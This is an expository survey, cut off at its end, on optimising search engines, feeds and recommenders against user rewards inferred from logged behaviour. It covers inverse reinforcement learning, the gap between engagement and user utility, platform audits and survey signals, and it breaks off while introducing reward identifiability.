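# Optimising Interactive Systems Against Inferred User Rewards: How Learned User Models Mislead the Optimiser

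## How a system is optimised against inferred user rewards

Interactive systems, such as search engines, news feeds, recommenders and chat assistants, are software that responds repeatedly to a user's actions. Designers want to increase what is usually called user utility, which is how good the interaction is for the user by the user's own considered judgement. They can't observe utility directly, but they can log engagement, such as clicks, likes, viewing time, session length and return visits. In one family of methods, the designer assumes that users act, more or less, to get what they value, estimates that value numerically from the logged actions, and then changes the system to raise the estimate.

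The estimate is the inferred reward. To infer it from users' actions, the designer has to assume how a user's reward produces those actions, and this assumption is the behavioural model. The inferred reward and the behavioural model together make up a user model, which predicts both what people will do and how much they will value it. The designer optimises the system against this model in place of real people, so errors in the model can mislead the optimisation. The designer may have inferred the reward wrongly, or people may change once the system changes. Simulated users, the programs that often take people's place in training and testing, may also not behave as people do.

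### A search engine as a decision problem

A search engine's designers cannot observe directly whether a user was satisfied, so they have to infer it from actions such as typing a query, clicking the third result, coming back after eight seconds and typing the query again with one word changed. A session with no click might come from a user who read the answer off the results page, or from one who gave up.

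Developers usually write an objective by hand, such as the number of clicks or a score for how near the top the relevant results appear, and tune the engine for it. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) object that such objectives depend on expert knowledge of one domain, are expensive to maintain and do not carry over from one task to another. They give the example of dialogue systems, where developers borrowed scores from machine translation that compare a reply with a reference text. These scores are a poor guide because a conversation allows many good replies. Li and colleagues propose inferring the objective from the logs instead.

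A user's session is modelled as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. A state s is what the search engine shows the user: the start page, a page of results or a document. An action a is something the user can do there, such as running a query, clicking a result or rewording the query. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the engine shows s′ next when the user takes action a in state s. The reward r(s) measures how much the user gains from reaching s. A discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a useful document three steps away counts for 0.73 of its full value. A policy π(a | s) describes the user's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state.

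The log records each session as a trajectory of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, but not the rewards. The designers control the transition function T, and the user controls the policy π and is the only one who experiences the reward r.

Most earlier work on search and dialogue cast the system as the party that acts and collects reward, with the user as its surroundings. Li and colleagues turn this round, on the grounds that it is the user who benefits. Write V(π, T) for the expected sum of discounted rewards that a user with policy π collects in a system with transition function T. They define the quality of a system as

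V\*(T) = max over π of V(π, T),

and the best system as the T that makes V\*(T) as large as possible. In words, the best search engine is the one in which a user who makes the best of it would do best. The definition is a generous one. An engine with an excellent filter buried in an obscure menu scores as well as if everybody used the filter, even if few people ever find it.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

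Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would account for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for observed behaviour that is optimal. Search users are not optimal. They misread snippets, click the wrong link and forget that a filter exists, and if the designer insists on strict optimality, a single misclick rules out every reward function under which it was a mistake. (Perfect behaviour would not settle the matter either, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.)

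The common remedy is to model the user as noisily rational, also known as a Boltzmann user, who might take any action but takes better ones more often. In the simplest version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return the user can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this noise lets the method treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. But a habit of always clicking the top result is not a random mistake, and the method will treat it as evidence that the user prefers whatever is at the top.

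Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the noise from single actions to whole trajectories. The designers describe each state by features, numbers they can compute from the log, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ. The probability of a trajectory ζ is then

P(ζ | θ) = exp(Σ r(s)) / Z(θ),

where the sum runs over the states in the trajectory, and Z(θ) adds up the same exponentials over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities total one. Two trajectories with the same summed reward are equally likely. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

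Suppose a session in a toy version of the search engine can go only three ways. The user reads a document at length, rewords the query and then reads a document at length, or rewords the query and quits. If a long read has a weight of 2 and a reworded query a weight of −0.5, the summed rewards are 2, 1.5 and −0.5, and the formula gives probabilities of 59, 36 and 5 per cent. Larger weights make the imagined user less noisy. If both are doubled, the probabilities become 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent.

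Ziebart and colleagues derive the exponential formula by maximising entropy. Many distributions over sessions would reproduce the average feature counts in the log, such as the average number of long reads. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as those averages permit, so that the model includes no preference the data do not require.

Designers find the weights by maximum likelihood. For each feature, they compare its average count in the log with its average count under the model, raise the weight if the log has more, lower it if the log has less, and repeat until the two agree. In the toy model above, the average session has 0.95 long reads and 0.41 reworded queries. If the averages in the log are 0.8 and 0.6, the weights settle at about 0.69 for a long read and exactly 0 for a reworded query. The weight of 0 implies that users are indifferent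 to rewording a query, but users who hated rewording, and did it only because the first results were bad, could leave the same log.

Scoring whole trajectories also changes what the model predicts. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A user who follows the action-by-action rule takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, only because of where the road forks. Under the trajectory formula, the user takes each route a third of the time. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the models to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. The maximum entropy model's predictions overlapped with the true routes for 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model and 72.4 per cent for a model that took the fastest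 road. The advantage over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. Taxi drivers are also an easy case, because they know the map and a given turn always leads to the same street.

The formula above is exact only where every action has one certain outcome. A search engine does not meet this condition, because the same query can bring up different results on different days. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with chance by multiplying in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still includes a version of the model in which random dynamics enter the trajectory distribution.

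Gleave and Toyer show how that can mislead. Suppose a user can reach a goal worth 1 by a long but certain path, or take a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. The certain path always has the higher expected return. Yet in the approximate model a trajectory with a high enough reward becomes likely however much luck it needs, and with a small enough discount factor the model predicts that the user will gamble. Their remedy is maximum *causal* entropy, which spreads probability only over the user's own choices, given what the user has seen so far. The policy becomes

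π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions, and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the states that might come next. This is again a Boltzmann user, but one whose expectations allow for their own future mistakes. Where chance plays no part, the causal version and the trajectory formula coincide.

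Li and colleagues print the trajectory formula without a term for chance, although the systems in their simulations have random transitions. For a search engine that shuffles its rankings, an estimate based on this formula would attribute some effects of the random shuffling to the user's preferences.

### The Interactive System Optimizer

Three papers developed the application of IRL to interactive systems. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the user as the decision-maker and the system as the environment. It used maximum entropy IRL to learn rewards from 4,694 visitor sessions at the information points of an archaeological museum, but did not use those rewards to change the system. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2019) added an algorithm, the Interactive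 System Optimizer (ISO), that alters the system to suit the inferred reward. The 2020 paper keeps the algorithm, states its assumptions and limitations, and adds a second simulation built from neural networks.

Each round of ISO begins with the designers inferring the reward r(s) from the logs. They use maximum entropy IRL when a weighted sum of features is enough to represent the reward. For more complex systems, Li and colleagues use adversarial IRL, which can represent the reward as a neural network and trains it in competition with a program that imitates the users.

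ISO next computes the user's policy by running reinforcement learning on the inferred reward in the current system, rather than estimating it directly from the logs. It treats the resulting policy as a description of what users do, so an error in the inferred reward affects both the goal of the optimisation and the forecast of how people will behave. The inference and policy steps are also slightly mismatched, because the first allows for users who make mistakes, while the second, as Li and colleagues describe it, computes the behaviour of a user who makes none.

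Then the roles swap. The system becomes the agent, the party that acts, and the user becomes its environment.

| | The user's problem | The system's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the user | the search engine |
| Environment | the search engine | the user |
| State | the page on the screen | that page plus what the user has just done |
| Action | click, reword the query, and so on | the page to show next |
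| Transition probabilities | T, how the engine responds | π, how the user responds |
| Reward | inferred r(s) | the same r(s) |

Say a user has typed "panda" on the start page. In the system's problem, the start page and the query together form the state, and the action is the results page the engine returns. The user's policy then determines what happens next, such as a click on a photograph after one kind of page or on an encyclopaedia entry after another. This setup works because the transition function T already has the form of a policy, in that it takes a page and a user action and assigns a probability to every page that could follow. Finding the best transition function for a given user is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Li and colleagues leave the choice of algorithm open.

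The designers replace the old transition function with the optimised one and release the new engine to users, who get used to it and change how they search. The designers then collect fresh logs, infer the reward again and optimise again, repeating the cycle until neither the system nor the users' policy changes. Real users take part only when the designers collect logs; the steps in between happen inside the user model. In their simpler simulation, Li and colleagues ran around 100 rounds, with 15,000 new sessions per round for each type of user behaviour they tried. The simulated users ended up with more true reward than they started with.

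If the reward stayed the same from round to round and both computations were exact, neither step of the loop could lower the return. The system picks the best transition function for the current user policy, and the user then picks the best policy for the new system. Both can keep their previous choice if nothing better is available. But the designers re-estimate the reward in every round, so returns from different rounds are measured against different rewards. Within a round, the loop raises the estimated return, and whether users are better off depends on how accurate the estimate is.

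If the designers could set the transition function freely, the best search engine would respond to every action, in every state, with the page that has the highest inferred reward. Real systems have steps that users cannot skip, so the optimisation needs constraints. Li and colleagues give the example of a booking service, which cannot send someone to the payment page before that person has chosen a hotel and a room, because the page needs that information. In their simpler simulation, they fix in advance which states can follow which and let only the probabilities change. In the neural simulation, they subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the new transition function and the initial one. The penalty also discourages abrupt changes, which users have trouble following in a system they know.

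Such constraints block shortcuts and limit how far a mistaken estimate can move the system, but they also limit how much good a correct one can do. Someone also has to write them. Li and colleagues' claim that their method needs no domain knowledge is too strong, because a designer still decides what counts as a state, which features describe it and which steps are obligatory. In the museum study, for instance, the researchers described a visitor's situation by the topic of the display, the position of the object and the time spent on it, sorted into three bands. None of these features could record that a visitor cared about something else, such as escaping a crowd.

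### What the method takes for granted

The 2020 paper lists seven assumptions. In plain words they are:

1. The system exists to serve its users, which means raising the utility they get from it and cutting the effort they spend.
2. Designers can improve the system step by step, and it is already of some use at the start.
3. Designers can change the system, but users still have to go through certain steps to finish a task.
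4. Users keep interacting because they get some value from doing so.
5. Users are roughly alike, in that they share a notion of utility which a single objective can approximate.
6. Users try to maximise their utility.
7. Users need not give explicit feedback, and their actions count as implicit signs of satisfaction or frustration.

Li and colleagues also assume, outside the list, that users adjust their behaviour to the new system after deployment and that the alternation between system and users eventually converges.

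A log can be treated as evidence of satisfaction only on the assumption that people continue because they get value. This assumption fits poorly with a remark in the same paper's introduction that users stop when they are either satisfied or frustrated. If that remark is right, session length alone cannot distinguish satisfied users from frustrated ones. On a search engine, the happiest user may leave the shortest log because they found the answer at the first attempt, while someone who rewords a query six times keeps interacting.

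The behavioural model assumes that users maximise their utility, and every inferred reward depends on this assumption. Li and colleagues draw on behavioural economics for support and weaken the claim to "approximately rational" behaviour. The weaker claim allows for noise in users' choices, but not for a user who reliably chooses against their own considered judgement. If a user opens gossip stories every evening and regrets it every night, the method still infers a reward for gossip from the log.

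Li and colleagues' earlier museum study counts against the assumption that users are alike. They fitted separate rewards to 3,559 adult sessions and 1,135 child sessions. Food was the most rewarding topic for both groups, but architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children, and death 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children. They reported no margins of error, so some of the differences may be chance. Still, a single reward fitted to all the sessions would have mainly described the adults, who supplied three quarters of them, and a museum guide optimised for it might well have steered children away from displays they liked. The 2017 paper opened with an example of this problem: a child who searches for "panda" will probably want pictures, whereas an adult may prefer to read an article. The later papers nevertheless treat the whole log as though one user had produced it.

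Li and colleagues assume convergence without proving it. The assumption requires users to learn each new version of the engine well enough to use it optimally before the designers collect the next logs, and to keep wanting the same things. Users must also click according to what they want now, without considering how the engine will later interpret those clicks. The simulations meet these conditions by construction, since the true reward stays fixed and the simulated user computes a new optimal policy for every new version of the system.

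The paper lists four limitations of ISO. Estimating the reward reliably takes many high-quality sessions, which are expensive to collect, and real systems serve different kinds of users, so the method would need personalised rewards. The quality of the final system depends heavily on the quality of the inferred reward, and adversarial IRL, the more powerful of the paper's inference methods, is hard to train on complex real behaviour. After the role swap, every response the system could give is an action, so a large system may have too many actions for reinforcement learning to handle. The experiments tested ISO only in simulation, and real systems may differ from the simulated ones.

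Li is more guarded still in *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-driven Objectives* (2020), the doctoral thesis that collects this work. Li describes ISO as "more like a theoretical guideline" and reports that the later applications, to dialogue systems, needed tuning and adaptation. Li says the need for many good trajectories is perhaps the main obstacle to using inferred rewards with real people. Li also points out that keeping people in the training loop is impractical, so developers use a simulated user instead. If the simulated user behaves differently from real users, the system may perform worse than expected when real people use it.

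## Choosing which user behaviour to count as reward

Before designers can infer a reward, they must decide which behaviour to treat as evidence of it. In the toy search engine above, they counted long reads and reworded queries and used IRL to estimate the weights. Most large platforms instead predict how likely a user is to click on an item, like it, share it or watch it to the end, multiply each prediction by a weight, and rank items by the total. Both methods assume that people do more of what they value, which economists call revealed preference. If this assumption fails for the chosen behaviour, a larger log or a better inference method will not correct the estimate.

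### The signals on offer

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists from large platforms, universities and a research institute. The paper sorts the signals a platform can use roughly as follows.

| Signal | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | clicks, likes, comments, viewing time | every session supplies it at once | people engage with things they do not value |
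| Retention | days active in a month | coming back is a separate decision from carrying on | slow to arrive, and hard to credit to one item |
| Item survey | a star rating, or "Is this post worth your time?" | asks for the user's own judgement | few people answer, and the wording affects the answers |
| User survey | satisfaction with the service as a whole | covers experiences that no single item explains | most ranking changes barely move it |
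| User control | "see less like this", mute, block | deliberate, and about the future | few people use most controls |
| Quality score | a grade from paid raters or a classifier | does not depend on the viewer's impulses | reflects the raters' idea of quality |

The workshop's participants found that actions which take more time, effort or intention, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, tend to matter more for retention. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Watch time corrects for misleading thumbnails, because viewers who are tricked into clicking soon close the video. It does not help when viewers keep watching but wish they had stopped, or when they withhold clicks on purpose to influence later recommendations.

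### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves them, and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. Like the well-meaning host, the paper's hypothetical platform aims only to make its users happy, but it harms them because it has the wrong model of them.

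The user in the model consumes a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive. Each item appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. System 2 is deliberate, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Every item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, and W is the value of that alternative. System 2 can end the session only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1, but it alone decides whether to visit.

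The wanted part of a session lasts until system 2 has had enough. It contains at least one item, so its expected length is 1/(1 − q). In the unwanted part, system 2 would like to leave, and the user carries on for as long as each item appeals to system 1. System 1 gets its first chance to prolong the session at the last item that system 2 wanted. The unwanted part can therefore have no items at all, and its expected length is p/(1 − p). Together these give

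expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected net utility = v/(1 − q) − W × expected length.

If the net utility would be negative, system 2 decides not to visit, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1, and the designers make the content steadily more moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness p | Expected items per session | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|
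| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | the user stays away (a visit would last 29 items) | 0 (a visit would be worth −9) |

The designers see sessions nearly double in length, while the user loses nine tenths of the benefit. Session length peaks at p = 10/11, where sessions run to 20 items and the user's net utility is zero. Just beyond that point the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". Engagement figures improve until the user leaves, so the platform gets no warning from them. Even then, the user quits only if they can forecast how a visit will turn out. Someone who underestimated p would keep coming back at a loss.

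Longer sessions could also mean that users are better off. If the designers had left p at 0 and made the content interesting for longer, by raising q to about 0.947, sessions would also have averaged 19 items, but the net utility would have been 19 instead of 1. Studying the whole distribution of session lengths wouldn't help either, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. For example, if each item is worth v = 6, a session with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 averages 11 items and is worth 49 to the user. Swapping the values, so that p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, gives the same distribution of session lengths but reduces the session's worth to 1.

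### When longer sessions do mean happier users

If system 1 never intervenes and every item has the same average value above W, net utility is proportional to session length, so designers can safely maximise length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content available can be worse for the user than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This can happen even if the user isn't impulsive, and a search engine that spread an answer over five pages would have the same effect.

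They also bound the damage. Suppose that no available content has a moreishness above α, and that the average value per item always lies within β of some figure v₀. Let L be the expected session length under the content that is best for the user. Then a platform that maximises engagement costs the user at most

2βL + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

When α and β are both 0.05, v₀ = 2, W = 1 and L = 10, the loss is at most about 1.1, while the best possible utility is around 10. Engagement is a good guide on a platform like this, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to a salad bowl.

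More moreish content can also be better content, since people often enjoy what grabs them. Suppose that, in the example above, the value per item rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. Net utility then rises from 10 to a peak of 14.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions average 12 items. A designer who maximised session length would go past the peak to p = 0.95, where sessions average almost 30 items and net utility has fallen to zero. An early experiment, run while p was still below 0.68, would have correctly shown engagement and satisfaction rising together.

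Designers can't infer p from session lengths, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other evidence they could use. If satisfaction in a survey after each session rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The number of users also helps, because moreish content can drive some people away while keeping the rest for longer. Suggesting a break is a more direct test, because users who are still interested will carry on afterwards, while those staying only because of system 1 will often leave. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, which in the example with p = 0.9 would be 10 items, compared with the 19 they actually consumed. However, it should not then minimise regretted time, because it could eliminate regret by having no users.

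The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p or q for any real platform. They also assume that items are drawn independently from one unchanging pool and that users do not form habits. Still, the model shows that even a well-meaning designer with unlimited data on session lengths cannot tell from that data alone whether users are better off.

### Popular items and rare favourites

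Engagement can be misleading even when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies users who always choose the option they like best. Engagement is misleading in this model because it counts a choice the same whether the user mildly likes the item or loves it.

In each round the platform shows two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have the same positive base utility for everyone, which is 1 in the main example. Niche items have a base utility of (1 − f)/f for enthusiasts, who are a small fraction f of users, and −1 for everyone else. If f is 0.01, an enthusiast gets 99. Averaged over all users, a niche item is worth zero, the same as taking neither item. Each option's utility also includes a random amount that differs by option and round, which makes the choice probabilities those of the Boltzmann user in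 the previous section. Here, though, the randomness represents passing variations in taste, not mistakes. Engagement is the number of rounds in which the user takes an item, and utility is the total value of what the user chose. Both totals use a discount factor, here written δ.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts for niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing only popular items. Such a platform therefore never finds out which users are enthusiasts. When shown two popular items, users take one in 84 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of the two with a niche item lowers that to 76 per cent for most users and raises it by at most 16 points for an enthusiast.

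Their alternative starts by showing one item of each type and updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be an enthusiast. It switches to showing only popular items once that estimate drops below its starting value. When enthusiasts are very rare and very keen, one round without a niche choice is enough to trigger the switch, and about 91 per cent of non-enthusiasts trigger it in the first round. The results below are relative to showing only popular items, in the limit as f approaches zero.

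| Discount factor δ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that looks far enough ahead would greatly increase utility while losing almost no engagement. But the size of the gain follows from the assumption that niche items are worth zero on average however few people like them, which means each enthusiast's enjoyment has to grow as enthusiasts become rarer. If one user in 10,000 is an enthusiast, that user accounts for the whole gain, and everyone else is slightly worse off for having seen niche items they did not want. This is a 53 per cent improvement only if one is willing to add up utility across people.

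The direction of the result is more robust than its size. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform with no information about the distribution of tastes. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds, then shows whichever type the user chose more often. When they drew niche tastes from a range of Pareto distributions, they again found a small loss of engagement and a larger gain in utility, provided that strong niche tastes were rare. They leave out satiation, changing preferences and many niches. The last omission understates the loss of engagement, since a platform with hundreds of niches to try on each user would lose more while it searched.

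### What Twitter users said they wanted

In the models, engagement and utility can diverge. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether they diverge on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown others like it, what emotions it expressed and aroused, and, if it was political, how partisan it was and how it made them feel about each side.

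Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), measured against the chronological timeline.

- Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD, and 0.75 SD among political tweets).
- Political tweets in it were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each), and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD).
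- Readers reported feeling more of all four emotions in the survey, with anger up by 0.27 SD and happiness by 0.12 SD.
- Users wanted the tweets in it slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but wanted the political ones less (0.18 SD).

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. In the audit, users liked the engagement ranking's choices slightly better overall, but the improvement was only 0.06 SD, which is small for a system that weighed ten kinds of predicted engagement. For political tweets, the engagement ranking did worse than the chronological one.

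The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline. It was also less partisan, though nearly all of that drop came from removing tweets by the other side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the timeline had much less of it and did not show people more from their own side. So stated preferences may need correcting too, at least if the designer cares about more than what each user asks for.

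This third timeline is an optimistic test because it ranked tweets by answers that people had already given, whereas a working platform would have to predict those answers. The audit also covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They had to consider every tweet, when normally they would have scrolled past many.

A newer audit of X, formerly Twitter, suggests that part of the problem lies in which kinds of engagement the ranking rewards. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly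 well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Participants' likes and reposts correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to disagree. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If a user argues with posts they dislike, a ranking with those weights will show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, and their evidence on engagement comes from only 961 actions by 149 people. Still, the difference between replies and other engagement gives designers a reason to check each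 kind separately before adding them up.

### Why engagement stays in the ranking

Platforms have good reasons to keep using engagement as a reward. One is that the alternatives provide much less data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a satisfaction survey on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The survey question appears on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those who see it respond. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, while every view supplies a watch time. A platform can train a model to predict the missing answers, but one platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. User controls also provide little data. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users use controls other than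 following accounts.

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platforms rank by engagement because it raises long-run retention compared with chronological feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report, from public figures, that time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months when researchers moved some users to largely chronological feeds in 2020. They also report that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

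In the two-system model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so a decision to visit is better evidence of utility than a decision to carry on. A rise in retention would therefore support engagement ranking. However, the public figures measure time and tweets seen, which moreish content would also increase. The workshop's participants said that retention fell too, but the evidence for this is mostly private. The comparison is also confounded, because the rankings that did better included quality scores and other terms besides predicted engagement.

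Engagement also responds quickly, which helps designers who run experiments for a week or two, but in two cases a two-week test would have led to the wrong decision. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising.

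### Adding surveys and other signals

Recent work mostly tries to supplement engagement rather than replace it. On Kuaishou, a handful of survey answers had little influence when one model learned from them together with billions of clicks and watch times. Li, He and colleagues gave the answers their own output and a small set of parameters that behavioural data could not overwrite. They then brought the main ranking closer to the answers using direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training that learns from pairs of better and worse options. In live tests, the change improved measures of satisfaction in several settings, and Kuaishou adopted it.

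As a check on the survey, its answers were compared with behaviour. People who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they usually did, and satisfied people had engaged more. This agreement suggests that people answer sensibly, but it also means that the survey adds most in the minority of cases where answers and behaviour disagree. Because the question appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, people never rate videos they skip immediately, so the survey misses any disagreement there.

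In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using item surveys in ranking improves retention, although several platforms had told them that it does. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, have since published such evidence from Meta. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and showed the question at random, including after skipped videos. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers for two other questions, about whether a video was worth the person's time and whether it matched their interests. Answers to the new question were better than the other surveys or engagement at predicting whether people came back the next day, and the advantage was largest for people with little history on the platform. In a 14-day test, adding a model of the answers to the ranking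 raised engagement, retention and content quality.

Answers to the new question had a correlation of 0.63 with answers to the one about time well spent, so the two questions overlap but are not interchangeable. A user can expect to return for more celebrity gossip and still consider the time wasted. A designer who chooses the survey question that best predicts return visits has chosen return visits as the reward, even though the data come from a survey.

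Other teams look for behaviour that is closer to a considered choice. Pinterest users save images to their own boards, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a change to the site that favours items users are likely to save and come back to. It reports that saves rose by 0.94 per cent on the part of the site that changed, and active users across the site by 0.1 per cent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) likewise identifies saves and deep exploration as the best predictors of long-term retention. It finds that large amounts of shallow browsing are often misleading after allowing for how much people were shown. It also found that people returned about two hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. This does not settle whether long sessions are good for people, since those who like a service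 most, or depend on it most, would both stay longer and return sooner.

In search, raters can grade how relevant a result is to the query, a signal that feeds lack because they have no query. *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026) compares training on graded relevance alone with training on relevance plus engagement, over 30,303 test queries. Training on relevance alone raised the share of relevant items in the top 25 from 0.794 to 0.873, and adding engagement raised it by only another 0.004. This small gain may understate engagement's value, because the test measured results by relevance grades and could hardly have detected anything that mattered to shoppers but not to graders. Engagement mainly helped to order items that were already relevant, which is a safer use of it than deciding which items are relevant.

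Users of a chat assistant sometimes volunteer their opinion. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measures the sentiment in developers' messages to a coding assistant. Developers who came back in the following four weeks had mostly been neutral in tone, while the messages of those who did not return ranged further into the negative. The study acknowledges that this association is loose, and people also stop using a tool because a project ends or a better tool appears. Some news readers, by contrast, leave hardly any data. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommender built for research that relies on regular surveys to learn whether these "passive" users are satisfied. The recommender's developers are considering paying people to answer.

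Users' answers also depend heavily on the question. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often received different answers when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger others. They found it hard to get users to rate anything below four on a five-point scale, and noted that "worth your time" sets a low bar, so it separates bad posts from acceptable ones but not acceptable from excellent. Answers to questions about the service as a whole, by contrast, change little. Even large changes to a ranking have typically moved measures such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 SD. Only the largest platforms have enough users to detect an effect that small, so a designer who sees no change cannot conclude that there was none.

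## Why the same logs fit several reward functions

Different rewards can predict the same behaviour, so designers may be unable to work out a user's reward even if they log the right behaviour, users choose exactly as the behavioural model assumes, and the log is endless. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would single out one value for it, and a user's reward is usually only partly identifiable. In everyday terms, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

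This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in use. A program that takes over a user's task in an unchanged system can usually work from any of them. The ambiguity is more likely to matter to designers who optimise a system, because they infer the reward under one transition function and then use it to choose another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this with the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change when policy does, so a pattern found under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

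### Three ways to change a reward

The reward r(s, a, s′) is the gain from taking action a on page s and arriving at page s′. Three kinds of change to this function help show what a log leaves undetermined.

**Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each page, with zero for the end of the session, and replaces the reward by

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

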